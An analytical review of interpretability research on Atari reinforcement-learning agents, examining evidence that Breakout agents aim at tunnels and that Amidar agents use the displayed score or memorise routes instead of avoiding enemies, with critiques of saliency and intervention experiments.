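Training favours getting the ball behind the wall, even though the software counts every brick as +1, because discounting gives more weight to earlier rewards. Suppose a ball hit from the paddle destroys one brick every 40 steps, while a ball behind the wall destroys one every 5 (both numbers are invented). With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward for the next twenty bricks is Σ 0.99^(40k) = 2.0 at the slow rate and Σ 0.99^(5k) = 12.3 at the fast rate, where k runs from 1 to 20. Training therefore reinforces whatever gets the ball behind the wall, which could be a skill of aiming at gaps or a habit of hitting the same spot repeatedly.

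### How the claim arose

The claim goes back to the 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues that introduced DQN. In *From Pixels to Actions*, two of its authors, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), told the public that DQN had come up with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies", such as digging a tunnel at one end of the Breakout wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind.

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded 120,000 game states from a DQN agent, together with the activity of the network's last hidden layer, and mapped them so that states with similar activity lie close together. The agent first carved a tunnel on the left side of the screen and then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. Once it entered the group of states they labelled as tunnel digging, it stayed there until the tunnel was open. The network's value estimate rose as the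 agent removed bricks from the tunnel and peaked when the last one fell.

Greydanus and colleagues applied their blur maps to an A3C agent and wrote that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. In their example, the far left of the wall was not salient at first, but it was salient 20 frames later and stayed so for the next 70 frames. They added that it is unclear how such agents learn and represent tunneling.

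That saliency was in the map for the value estimate. The map for the choice of action mostly highlighted the ball and the paddle. A trained A3C agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions, so the value map is weak evidence of where the agent is trying to send the ball.

### Three readings

"The agent has learned to tunnel" can mean at least three things.

| Reading | Meaning | Prediction |
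|---|---|---|
| The agent produces tunnels | In ordinary games, one column empties well before the others | Tunnels appear in recorded games. Nothing follows about altered walls |
| The agent recognises tunnels | The network responds to an open or nearly open column as such | The value estimate changes when a researcher opens or closes a column anywhere in the wall |
| The agent aims at tunnels | The agent chooses rebounds that send the ball to such a column | The ball goes to a nearly open column more often than to the same place in a full wall, and follows the column when it moves |

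Recordings of play are enough to show that the agent makes tunnels, and nobody seriously disputes this. But an agent could make tunnels without recognising them. If it tends to return the ball along the same path, each shot removes the next brick on that path until there is a hole through the wall.

The rising value estimate in Zahavy and colleagues' DQN is some evidence that the agent recognizes tunnels, but only those it dug itself, on the left. The score was also rising and the number of bricks falling during those games, so the network could have been responding to either. An emulator bug sometimes let the ball slip through before the tunnel was complete, and the network gave those states high values too. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents how the game works and not just its pixels. But it also suggests that the network gives high values when the ball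 is about to hit many bricks, whether or not there is an open column.

Another possibility is that the agent has no concept of digging a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already", as Nikulin and colleagues speculated in 2019 about one of their agents. Atrey and colleagues include their claims in a survey. Such an agent would be drawn to gaps regardless of what lies behind them.

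### Moving the tunnel and measuring saliency

Atrey and colleagues tested the claim on an agent trained with A2C for 40 million steps in Toybox, the editable copy of the game. Their hypothesis was that if bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partially complete tunnel, so it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

They started with a frame in which a tunnel was strongly salient and edited the stored game state in four ways:

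- They mirrored the bricks from left to right and left the ball and paddle where they were.
- They mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle together.
- They shifted the bricks sideways by various numbers of pixels.
- They shifted the bricks and also moved the ball and paddle to the far left.

If the network responds to tunnels as such, the saliency should move with the tunnel, but neither mirrored frame showed a mirrored pattern of saliency. Shifting the bricks left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them right made it more salient. The paddle was on the right in the original frame, so the tunnel might have mattered more when it was closer to the paddle. The researchers therefore also moved the ball and paddle, and the saliency still depended on location.

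The second edit, a full mirror image, is the cleanest of the four because it preserves the ball's distances to the tunnel and the side walls. A person could play the mirrored game just as well by swapping left and right. Moving only the bricks changes the distance between the ball and the tunnel, and a player who did aim at tunnels might reasonably care less about one that is hard to reach. Shifting everything sideways changes the distance to the side walls, which the ball bounces off. Shifting the brick wall by part of a brick's width also creates a state that can't occur in the game, whereas another player might well produce the mirrored brick pattern.

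Atrey and colleagues conclude that the popular hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels, which is a fair conclusion about whether the agent recognizes tunnels. They also write that the presence of the tunnel is not responsible for the saliency in the original frame, but their test does not establish this. The edits show that a tunnel is not enough to produce the saliency. To find out whether it is necessary, they would have had to fill in the tunnel, leave everything else in place and redraw the saliency map.

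The larger limitation is that all of these results are about saliency. Atrey and colleagues do not report where the agent sent the ball in any of the altered games, so it might have aimed at the mirrored tunnel, or it might never have aimed at the original one.

### Leaving one brick in a column

Tosch and colleagues had already run a test of behaviour in 2018. They trained two agents with PPO2 in Toybox, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. Both played well, the first averaging 407 points a game and the second 777, out of a possible 864 (two walls worth 432 points each).

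The experiment used a separate board for each brick in the wall. On each board, all the other bricks in that brick's column were missing and the rest of the wall was intact, so one hit on the remaining brick would open a tunnel. The frozen agent played each board 30 times, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human playing time. A lost ball or a timeout counted as a failure. The measure was the median number of steps before the agent hit that brick.

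If the agent aims at nearly finished tunnels, it should knock out the last brick quickly wherever that brick is. But the median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps, or about 1 to 27 seconds if a step is the usual four frames.

Tosch and colleagues (2019) report that, with the longer-trained agent, one column in the centre fell very quickly. The column to its left and some bricks in the upper left took a bit longer, and the remaining bricks all took about the same time. The agent trained for 10 million steps preferred to send the ball to the right side of the screen instead. When the researchers watched the games, they saw both agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. They felt comfortable rejecting the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels in general.

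This also counts against Nikulin and colleagues' suggestion, at least for these two agents. A standard PPO2 agent sees only the last few frames, so it can target a spot it has hit before only by responding to the gap on the screen. The test boards had an obvious gap in one column, but in most positions the ball did not reach the gap any sooner than it reached other places. The results fit better with a habit tied to a fixed place on the screen.

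The habit may be very simple. In a related test, described below, Tosch and colleagues noticed that the agent typically placed the paddle so that the ball went straight up after the launch. This would explain why bricks in one central column fell within a second or so, even if the agent was not aiming at tunnels.

### Launch angles and stalled rallies

The launch-angle test makes it less likely that the agents failed only because the edited boards disrupted their play. An agent that has memorised a sequence of moves, for example, might play badly as soon as anything changes.

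Here Tosch and colleagues left the wall unchanged and varied the ball's starting direction in 5-degree steps, giving 72 directions. Each agent played 30 trials per direction, with one life per trial. A ball launched horizontally bounces between the side walls forever, because the game has no gravity, so those trials scored nothing. The agents did well from the other directions, although their scores varied a lot from trial to trial. In the 2018 results, they report that the agent trained for 50 million steps cleared the whole wall at least once from every starting angle, presumably excluding the horizontal ones. Many of these angles did not occur at the start of its training games.

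The agent must respond to the ball at least well enough to keep returning it, which a fixed list of moves can't do. So its failure to go for nearly finished tunnels was not a general failure to play in unfamiliar situations.

The same agent had more trouble with vertical launches. It sometimes kept the ball exactly in the middle of the board, hitting it repeatedly with the centre of the paddle without making any progress. A ball travelling straight up and down removes the bricks above it one at a time, and once they are gone it bounces between the ceiling and the paddle. A stalled vertical rally therefore means that the ball is already going through an open tunnel. During these rallies, the agent doesn't hit the ball slightly off centre, which would be enough to reach the bricks on either side.

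Zahavy and colleagues saw something similar in their DQN. When few bricks remained, the ball often bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them. Both observations suggest that keeping the ball in play and aiming it are separate abilities, and that these agents had learned the first much better than the second.

### Earlier tests with other layouts

Researchers had tried altered versions of Breakout before Toybox existed. For *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues built their own version of the game to compare A3C with a method they had invented, the Schema Network. It learns local rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. A Schema Network receives a list of objects instead of a picture, so the researchers gave some of the A3C agents extra input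 that labelled the objects, to make the comparison fairer.

They tested the trained agents, without further training, on five altered games:

- **Offset paddle:** the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- **Middle wall:** an obstacle in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it.
- **Random target:** a group of bricks vanishes when the ball hits any of them and reappears somewhere else.
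- **Juggling:** there are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in the air.
- **Half negative bricks:** bricks of some colours cost a point, and all of them are on one half of the wall.

A3C had trained on the standard layout for every game except the last, for which the agents had trained on walls with the penalty bricks placed at random. The table gives average scores per game.

| Agent | Offset paddle | Middle wall | Random target | Juggling | Half negative bricks |
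|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, picture only | 0.60 | 9.55 | 6.83 | −39.35 | −3.80 |
| A3C, picture and object labels | 11.10 | 8.00 | 6.88 | −17.52 | 1.55 |
| Schema Network | 41.42 | 35.22 | 21.38 | −0.11 | 5.77 |

A3C did poorly on all three of the games that require aiming. The half-negative wall is the most relevant to tunnels because it tests whether the agent sends the ball to the better part of the wall. Kansky and colleagues interpret A3C's near-zero scores there as showing no preference for either half. The Schema Network's scores show that much better play was possible in most of these layouts, although its lead on the half-negative wall is modest relative to the spread of the scores.

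The A3C results are weak evidence about aiming, though, because the picture-only agents also did badly with the offset paddle. They averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 20, in a game that needs no new aim, where the player only has to keep hitting the ball with a paddle that is slightly higher up. If moving the paddle by a few pixels is enough to ruin an agent's play, its low score with a wall in the way could have the same cause.

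These agents had also trained on only 200,000 frames, compared with tens of millions of steps for the Toybox agents. Kansky and colleagues give no score for them on the standard game, so nobody can calculate how much the changes lowered their scores. For the first four games, the A3C figures are averages of the best two training attempts out of five, which if anything overstates A3C's performance.

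The Toybox tests are more informative because the launch-angle test showed that those agents could keep the ball in play under changed conditions. This makes it harder to attribute their slowness in clearing most last bricks to general fragility.

### How far the evidence reaches

Atrey and colleagues and Tosch and colleagues both expected an agent that understands tunnels to treat the left and right sides of the board alike. Nothing in the design of a standard Atari network makes it do this. Its convolutional layers detect the same pattern in different places, but a filter that responds to the left edge of a gap need not respond to the right edge. The layer after these has separate weights for every position. So what the network learns about a tunnel on the left doesn't automatically carry over to one on the right, and if the agent always digs on the left, training never corrects this.

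A lack of symmetry disproves the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, but the agent may still aim at tunnels in its usual place. To test this, a researcher could keep the gap in the agent's usual column and change only whether one more hit would open it.

The one-brick-left test also lacks a baseline for how hard each brick is to hit. A brick in the top row of an otherwise empty column sits at the end of a narrow channel, and even a player with perfect aim may need several attempts to hit it. The reported medians therefore reflect both this difficulty and the agent's preferences.

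The closest thing to a baseline is the 2018 test in which Tosch and colleagues removed every brick except one. The medians ran from 20 to 400 steps, almost the same range as with the wall in place, with no obvious pattern across positions. Tosch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned only to survive, without targeting the ball. But an almost empty board is very different, because the ball no longer bounces off other bricks.

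An intact wall would be a better comparison for bricks in the lowest row. Such a brick is equally exposed from below whether the column above it is full or empty, but an agent that aims at tunnels should destroy it sooner when the column is empty. This comparison doesn't work for higher bricks, because in an intact wall the bricks below cover them. For a higher brick, the researcher could clear the bricks below it in both boards and the bricks above it in only one. The holes below the target would be equally deep, but a single hit would open a tunnel only in the board where the bricks above are also gone. If the agent destroys the target equally fast in both boards, the nearly finished tunnel makes no difference to it.

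Recording where the ball first reaches the wall after each return would be better still. Clearing times measure this only indirectly, and the remark that the agents hit the ball to predictable places comes from watching them play, not from counts.

The tests also covered few agents. The saliency test used one A2C agent and the one-brick-left test used two PPO2 agents, all trained in Toybox. None was a DQN, the kind of agent the original claim was about. Agents also differ in where they dig. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied and the A3C agent of Greydanus and colleagues both dug on the left, while the two PPO2 agents favoured the right and the centre. These differences are consistent with habits picked up in training, but with so few agents of each kind, nobody can separate the effects of the algorithm, the length of training and the random seed.

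On present evidence, Atari agents produce tunnels, but two strong PPO2 agents probably did not aim at them in general. No one has tested whether the 2015 DQN aimed at its tunnel.

### Newer agents

A brief search found no rerun of the one-brick-left test on newer agents, though one may exist. JAXtari would be fast enough for it, but someone would first have to write a modification for the bricks.

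*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a different approach with an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. In some levels, the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and without intervention it takes the short one. The researchers use probes, simple models that detect a concept in a network's internal activity, to find patterns that represent where the agent will and will not go. They then add those patterns to the network's memory, marking the short path as one the agent will never take and the long path as the one it will, and check whether the agent changes its route.

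Researchers could run a similar experiment in Breakout by looking for activity in the agent's network that predicts which column the ball will hit next. If changing that activity sent the ball to a different column, the result would be much stronger evidence of aiming than a bright patch on a saliency map.

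## Amidar: does the agent use the displayed score?

The tunnel claim is about bricks, which every Breakout player watches. In Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score, which a player could safely ignore.

In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid and tries to cover all of them while avoiding enemies. According to the Farama Foundation's *Amidar* page in the Arcade Learning Environment documentation, the player earns points for each new stretch of line and extra points for colouring in a whole box. At one point in the game the enemies turn into chickens, which the player can catch for more points. Tosch and colleagues add that a jump button lets the player get past enemies. They also note that the game is deterministic, so the same moves from the start always lead to the same board and score.

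Atrey and colleagues used A2C to train an agent on the Toybox version of Amidar for 40 million steps. The agent's yellow figure was salient almost all the time, as one would expect. The displayed score was often just as salient throughout the game, though its salience varied.

Other researchers had noticed the same thing in other games. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the second wall in Breakout looks exactly like the first except for the score, so an agent that has overfitted to the score pixels might struggle with it. They suggested training an agent without those pixels. Mott and colleagues (2019) reported that their agent attended to the score, among other things, and called the score important for calculating the value function.

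### What the score could be doing

Atrey and colleagues offer two explanations for why the score is salient. The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it may have built a lookup table that links each score to an action, which could work because the game is deterministic. They write the second explanation in their fixed form for hypotheses: the score is salient ⟹ the agent has learned to use it as a guide to traverse the board, resulting in similar paths from game to game.

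Under the lookup explanation, the agent uses the score to tell how far along its route it is. This works because an agent that always takes the same route passes through the same scores in the same order. But the score doesn't change while the player walks along a line it has already filled in, so it can't mark progress there. The agent can also tell where it is in the game from other information, such as the pattern of filled lines and the positions of the enemies, so it doesn't need the score to repeat a route.

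The association with reward could mean two things. The score might affect only the value estimate, which a trained A2C agent doesn't use to choose its actions, so changing the score would not change how the agent plays. Or a rising score might make the agent more likely to continue what it is doing.

Alternatively, the agent may not use the score at all, but unusual digits may still disturb the network and lead to bad moves.

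### Four changes to the score

To test the lookup explanation, Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways while the trained agent played.

| Change | New score | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0 | every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random values | a random number from 1 to 200 | every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed value | one number from 0 to 200 | the whole game |
| Countdown | 3,000 at first, then lower by 1 to 20 each time | every step |

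They recorded the accumulated reward and the average saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box around the score over the first 1,000 steps of a game, and averaged both over 50 samples.

All four changes reduced reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died early, according to Atrey and colleagues. They plot the reductions as curves but don't give numbers. The saliency of the score over time stayed very close to what it was in the unaltered game. Since the agent played differently while the saliency maps stayed much the same, Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour.

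They also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency, each measured at every step against the unaltered game. With object saliency maps, the correlation was 0.274 for the intermittent reset, 0.142 for random values, 0.119 for the countdown and 0.041 for the fixed value. Even at the highest correlation, one change accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance in the other (0.274² = 0.075). With maps made by blurring, the correlations were slightly negative, between −0.10 and −0.02.

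The paper is inconsistent about whether these correlations are significant. According to its text, the p-values are insignificant for all but one change, but in the full results for object saliency, only the p-value for the fixed value is insignificant (p = 0.20). The p-values deserve little weight in either version because they match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent observations. The steps are not independent, since the accumulated reward at each one includes everything earned before it. The main conclusion still holds because the correlations are weak whether or not they are significant.

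### What each explanation predicts

The four changes should affect the agent differently depending on how it uses the score.

| Explanation | Intermittent reset | Random values | Fixed value | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score affects only the value estimate | no change in play | no change in play | no change in play | no change in play |
| A rising score encourages the agent to carry on | some harm, since the score still rises between resets | harm | harm, since the score never rises | most harm, since the score keeps falling |
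| The score is a clock | the agent keeps returning to its opening moves | moves from different parts of the route, in no order | the same few moves again and again | confusion at first, then moves in roughly reverse order |
| Unusual digits disturb the network | some harm | some harm | least harm, since the digits are familiar and still | most harm at the start, when the number is largest |

The first explanation, that the score affects only the value estimate, fails if the measured rewards are sound, because changing the score affected play. The score may well inform the value estimate too.

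Choosing among the other three explanations is harder without exact figures for how far performance fell. Atrey and colleagues single out the reset and the random values, the two changes in which the numbers follow no order, as the ones that degraded performance. If the agent therefore coped better with the fixed value and the countdown, that counts against both the second explanation and the simple form of the clock explanation. An agent that relied on the score alone to find its place could not do so if the score never changed.

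The results are still consistent with a weaker version of the clock explanation, in which the agent uses the score together with the filled lines and the enemies, and can rely on the other cues as long as the score doesn't jump around. They are also consistent with the disturbance explanation, although the countdown fits it less well. A number that starts at 3,000 and changes at every step should disturb a network at least as much as a familiar number that changes every 5 to 20 steps.

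### Problems with the design

The lookup explanation is about paths, but the experiment measured reward. An agent can leave its usual route and still score well, or follow it and die because it reaches a junction a moment late. Toybox stores the player's position, so the experiment could have compared the routes directly.

The new scores also created situations that the agent could not have met in training. In Amidar the score depends on what the player has done, so the agent has seen a score of 0 and a half-filled board, but never both at once. Witty and colleagues disrupted an agent's play by filling in a single segment. An agent that fragile might play worse after almost any mismatch, whether or not it uses the score.

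The countdown may also have shown the agent unfamiliar scores. Atrey and colleagues chose values from 0 to 200 for the other changes, which suggests that ordinary scores in this part of the game are fairly low. If so, the agent had probably seen few scores near 3,000, if any. The countdown may have run out during the test, since at 10 points per step it reaches zero after 300 steps. The paper doesn't say what the display showed after that. If it stayed at zero, most of the game tested how the agent responded to a fixed score.

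No condition made an equally large change elsewhere on the screen. Putting flickering digits in an empty corner would have shown how much of the drop in performance comes from flickering digits in general.

Early deaths make the averages harder to interpret. If an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues kept its last reward for the remaining steps and set its saliency to zero. Keeping the last reward is reasonable for a running total, since a dead player earns nothing more, but a low average could then mean that agents scored more slowly while alive or that they died sooner.

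Setting the saliency to zero is more of a problem. After a death, the reward falls further behind the unaltered game while the saliency stays at zero, so part of the correlation between the reward and saliency differences comes from how the researchers filled in the missing steps. The zeros are also hard to reconcile with the finding that saliency stayed close to normal. If many of the 50 games had ended early, the zeros should have lowered the average, unless the unaltered games ended about as early. Plotting only the games still in progress at each step would avoid both problems.

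Finally, the 50 samples all come from one trained agent. They show how much that agent's results vary from game to game, but another training seed might have produced an agent that ignores the score.

### Whether the reward included the altered score

Changing the score can also corrupt the measurement of reward. Foley and colleagues explain that learning programs typically calculate reward from the change in score since the previous step. A program that does this will count an experimenter's edits to the score as points won or lost.

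Without any adjustment, the changes add up to

Σ (score_t − score_{t−1}) = score_T − score_0

where t runs from 1 to the last step, T. Everything in between cancels out. With a fixed score the total would be zero even if the agent played perfectly, and with a countdown from 3,000 to 0 it would be −3,000. If the software ignored decreases and counted only increases, random values would instead make a poor player look good.

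This would have affected the curves that Atrey and colleagues use to measure the agent's behaviour, but not how the agent played, because a frozen agent does not learn from the reward. They don't explain how they calculated reward while the score was changing, so we can't tell from the paper alone whether they kept the reward separate from the score.

They attribute the falls to early deaths, which is somewhat reassuring because a countdown that subtracted thousands of points would have been hard to miss. Smaller errors would be harder to spot. A repeat of the experiment could avoid the issue by counting filled segments instead of points, or by changing only the displayed digits and leaving the stored score alone.

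### Removing the score display

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) reports the most direct later test, which was done on reward models. These are networks that learn to predict from the screen whether the game has just given a reward. A reward model doesn't play the game, but it receives the same kind of picture as an Atari agent.

The researchers used the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues to make saliency maps for two games. In Breakout, the ball was usually the most salient thing on the screen, while in Seaquest it was the score. This is because Seaquest updates the displayed score at the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without being able to read them. Breakout updates the display one step late, so it can't be used this way.

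Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen and reran the same trained models. The Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier. Here the maps had correctly indicated which model depended on the display. This test is easier to interpret than the one in Amidar because the correct output is known at every step and the researchers could explain why Breakout and Seaquest differ.

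They also trained PPO agents to play both games, with and without the score on the screen, for 10 million steps each. These are the returns for agents that learned from the game's real reward and for agents that learned from a reward model's predictions:

| Game | Real reward, score shown | Real reward, score removed | Predicted reward, score shown | Predicted reward, score removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
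| Breakout | 360.3 | 258.5 | 141.9 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | 1,746 | 934 | 712 | 540 |

Agents can evidently learn both Breakout and Seaquest without seeing the score. Training them this way is a partial version of the experiment that Zahavy and colleagues had suggested. With the real reward, the return was 28% lower without the display in Breakout and 47% lower in Seaquest. The figures come without any measure of spread, and differences between training runs could account for much of the gap, so these results don't establish that the agents had been using the score.

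These agents also trained without the display from the start, so their returns show how well an agent can play without it, but not whether an agent trained with the display relies on it. To test for reliance, a researcher would have to train an agent with the score visible, freeze its weights, and then black out the digits for whole games.

In Seaquest, removing the score made the reward model's predictions much noisier, but an agent trained on those predictions still reached 540, compared with 712 with the score shown. A large change in a network's output need not produce an equally large change in behaviour. Atrey and colleagues found the reverse in Amidar, where the agent's behaviour changed but the saliency maps hardly did.

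### Tools for a better test

Newer software makes it easier to repeat the Amidar experiment properly. JAXtari, by Delfosse and colleagues, lets researchers hide individual variables, and its games return the reward separately from the game state. A researcher would still have to check how each game calculates that reward. Seaquest might be a better place to start, because it is among the 15 games in their benchmark and Amidar is not.

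A small change to the displayed score would be the most informative. Suppose an agent always turns left at a certain junction when the score is 60 and right when it returns at 90. If a researcher changes the displayed score from 60 to 90 just before the first visit, an agent that uses the score as a clock should turn right. An agent that is only disturbed by the mismatch might do anything, and one that ignores the score should still turn left.

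Comparing agents trained with different amounts of randomness would also help. The Farama Foundation lists some versions of Amidar in which the game always executes the agent's chosen action and others, including version 5, in which it repeats the previous action instead with a probability of 25%. A memorised route is much less useful when the player sometimes misses a turn. If the agent uses the score to keep its place on such a route, agents trained with randomly repeated actions should depend on the score less.

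## Amidar: does the agent avoid enemies or repeat a learned route?

Five enemies patrol the lines of Amidar, and touching one kills the player. A trained agent survives long enough to score well. It may have learned to avoid the enemies, or it may be repeating a route that happens to miss them.

In ordinary games, avoiding enemies and repeating a learned route look the same, because the enemies move on a fixed schedule. Witty and colleagues describe enemies that move at constant speed along fixed tracks, and their simulator stores the enemies' positions in a table with one entry for each time step. Tosch and colleagues watched the game and also concluded that the enemies move in fixed loops, probably read from a lookup table. The player's actions don't affect where an enemy will be at a given time step. Since the game also has no randomness, a route that gets past every enemy once will do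 so every time, and training reinforces it just as it would reinforce avoiding enemies.

### Why it isn't enough to move an enemy

The obvious test is to put an enemy in the player's way. Under a timetable, though, the position of enemy i at the next step is

p_i(t + 1) = table_i(t + 1)

The enemy's current position, p_i(t), does not appear on the right-hand side, so if a researcher moves an enemy at step t, it will "teleport", as Tosch and colleagues put it, to the next location in the table at step t + 1. An agent that ignored the enemy completely would usually survive the move.

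For the move to last, the next position has to depend on the current one:

p_i(t + 1) = rule(p_i(t), direction of travel, layout of the lines)

So the researcher has to change the movement rule before moving the enemy. A milder option is to keep the timetable but make one enemy run a few steps early or late for the whole game.

"Repeating a learned route" can also mean two things. The agent might make a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what is on the screen, or it might have learned which move to make at each familiar screen. The second kind of agent responds to what is on the screen, but it may choose poorly when it reaches a screen it hasn't seen.

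| Change | Fixed list of moves | Route tied to familiar screens | Avoiding enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove some enemies | same route, same survival | route may break down | survival at least as good |
| Make one enemy early or late | same route, some collisions | route may break down, some collisions | little change |
| Fill in a few segments beforehand | same route, slightly less reward | route may break down | little change |
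| Give the enemies a new movement rule | same route, many collisions | route may break down, many collisions | the agent dodges, as far as the new game allows |

### Four movement rules in Toybox

Tosch and colleagues (2019) changed the movement rule for an A2C agent that had trained only with the timetable. They compared four conditions:

- **Timetable:** the enemies move as they did in training.
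- **Amidar movement:** each enemy keeps a diagonal heading and reverses its vertical direction at the top or bottom of the board and its horizontal direction at the sides. Tosch and colleagues take this rule from Wikipedia's description of the game.
- **Random:** each enemy picks a random direction at every junction.
- **Target:** each enemy makes random turns until the player is in its line of sight, then heads for the player.

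The enemies normally start far from the player, so the agent made easy progress at first under all four rules. It had fewer chances to score later, as the enemies closed in. Early points are therefore little evidence of whether the agent avoids enemies, and a total score combines them with the later points, which matter more for testing avoidance.

For this reason, the researchers added a "ganging up" test, in which the enemies start close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well. At first, this looks like good evidence that it avoids enemies, since it escaped an unfamiliar threat at close range.

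Tosch and colleagues found that the agent used up its jumps at the beginning of the game. A jump takes the player past an enemy, so the agent could survive the ambush without choosing a safe path. When they reran the tests without jumps, the player died quickly under the rules that differed from the timetable. They concluded that agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies "so much as memorize their observed paths".

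In the paper's description of the runs without jumps, "the baseline performs similar" could refer to the usual starting positions or to the timetable. In either case, the agent died quickly when the enemies started nearby and followed a new rule.

The timetable condition is a poor comparison for the ambush because enemies placed near the player return to their scheduled positions one step later. The agent's survival there is therefore not evidence that it avoids enemies.

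The jump is also hard to interpret. Jumping over a nearby enemy is a way of avoiding it, and a person in the same position would probably do the same. The interpretation depends on whether the enemies triggered the jumps. If the agent also jumps at the start of a normal game, with no enemy near, then the jumps are part of its usual opening and only happened to help. If it jumps only when enemies are close, it has learned a form of avoidance, which the test without jumps prevented it from using. Tosch and colleagues don't report how often it jumped in normal games.

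The experiments also don't show how well any player could do without jumping when five enemies start nearby and, under the last rule, chase the player. A quick death might be hard to avoid. An agent trained under these conditions would have provided a baseline.

The scores for the ambush and for play without jumps also come from a single agent. Tosch and colleagues ran 30 trained agents under all four rules, but only from the usual starting positions and with the jump available. Those conditions are the least informative about whether an agent avoids enemies.

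### Changing the board before the game starts

Witty and colleagues (2018) changed the start of the game and kept the timetable the same. Their agents were DQNs with several later improvements to the network and its training, and the main agent stopped improving after about 50 million training actions. A journal version of the study appeared in November 2021.

These agents had five movement actions, and the paper lists no jump among them. If the agents couldn't jump, jumping can't have confused the results as it did in Toybox.

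The researchers made five kinds of change to the game, each producing a position that no sequence of moves could reach from the normal start. For each kind, they also trained a benchmark agent on the altered game. The last column shows that agent's reward as a percentage of the main agent's reward in the normal game.

| Change | Details | Benchmark agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies removed | one to four of the five, at random | 14% |
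| Enemy shifted | one random enemy, 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Segment added | one new vertical line segment in a random place | 94% |
| Segments filled | one to four non-adjacent segments, at random | 77% |
| Player moved | a random free tile, with at least one tile between the player and any enemy | 90% |

They used two measures. The first is total accumulated reward:

TAR_π(s) = E_π [ Σ_{k≥1} R(s_{t+k}) | s_t = s ]

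This is all the reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy π. Unlike a Q-value, it does not discount later rewards. The second is value estimate error:

VEE_π(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

Here v̂(s) is the network's estimate of the discounted reward to come, and v_π(s) is the average discounted reward the agent then earns. If the network estimates 8 and the agent earns 2, the error is 6. A positive error means the estimate was too high.

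The second measure makes up for a weakness in the first, which is that a low total may only mean that the position was hopeless. A network that can recognize a hopeless position should give it a low value, and its error will then be near zero.

### The agent that stood still

The agent did worst when some segments were already filled or when the player started in a different place. In both cases it mostly stayed in place, and the game often ended before it filled any segment.

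This result rules out a fixed list of moves, at least for this agent. Filling a segment doesn't block the player or affect the enemies, whose movement depends on elapsed time. An agent replaying a fixed list would have followed its normal route past the same enemies and lost only the reward for the filled segments. This agent must have been responding to the screen image, and the filled segments changed its response.

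The result doesn't fit a general skill of avoiding enemies any better, because standing still on a line that enemies patrol is a bad way to avoid them.

One possible reason is that if the action with the highest Q-value doesn't move the player, the next picture is almost the same as the last, so the same action is likely to have the highest Q-value again. Witty and colleagues did not test this, but they did compare the activity of the network's last layer in the test positions with its activity in training. The agent tended to play worse the further this activity was from anything in training, and it was especially far in positions with filled segments or a moved player.

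The network's value estimates were also wrong in the altered games, where it always overestimated how well it would do. In the normal game, its errors were small and about as often too high as too low. It made the same overestimates in positions that the agent could have reached but normally didn't. Witty and colleagues produced these positions by having the agent take over partway through games played by four human players or by other trained agents, or by making it take 10 or 20 random actions.

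The researchers add that high errors went with low rewards, and infer that the agent's ability to choose well is related to its ability to judge a position. Some of that relationship is automatic, because the error is calculated from the reward. If the network's estimate stays at 8 while the reward falls from 8 to 2, the error rises from 0 to 6. They also divided each error by the total reward before plotting it, which makes the errors look larger when rewards are small. The network's constant overestimation is more informative because it shows that the network did not detect that its play was about to collapse.

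### Fifty random actions at the start of training

Witty and colleagues trained another agent whose every training game began with 50 random actions. It did better than the main agent in every condition. It collected almost twice as much reward in the five altered games and when it took over from human players. With one enemy shifted, it did nearly as well as the benchmark agent that had trained on shifted enemies.

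The likely reason is that random openings break the link between the time and the player's position. In normal training, the enemies are in the same arrangement every time the game reaches step 50, and the player is at about the same point on its route. After 50 random actions, the enemies are still in that arrangement, but the player could be in many places. One memorised route is no longer enough, so the agent has to learn what to do from each of them.

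This agent may still not have learned to avoid enemies. The enemies always followed the same timetable in training, so it might have learned many routes instead of one. The best evidence that it learned something more general is that it did well when an enemy was shifted, which made the timetable partly wrong.

Other changes to training had smaller effects. Agents saved earlier in training did slightly better in altered games than the fully trained agent, but scored lower in the normal game. Halving the size of the fully connected layers helped more than the other reductions in network size, and removing a convolutional layer helped especially when the enemies had changed.

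The researchers also changed the enemies' movement rule, but only for agents that could learn again. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network for 25 million steps with enemies that responded to the layout of the lines. If the frozen layers had learned a useful description of the game, the agents should have adapted well. The agents with random openings did not consistently do better, despite their advantage in the other tests. Because the agents were retrained, this experiment doesn't show how the original agent would have reacted to the new enemies.

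### A benchmark of 14 percent

The benchmark agent, trained on a version of Amidar without enemies, collected only 14% of the normal reward. This is very strange because removing enemies should make the game easier.

The game cannot be that hard, because the main agent's usual moves would still work. The remaining enemies move on the same schedule as before, so a player who repeated those moves exactly would meet no new danger and would collect about as much reward. (The reward could be slightly lower, because the player can catch enemies for points at one stage of the game and there are now fewer to catch.) A score of about 100% is therefore possible, so the 14% must reflect a failure to learn.

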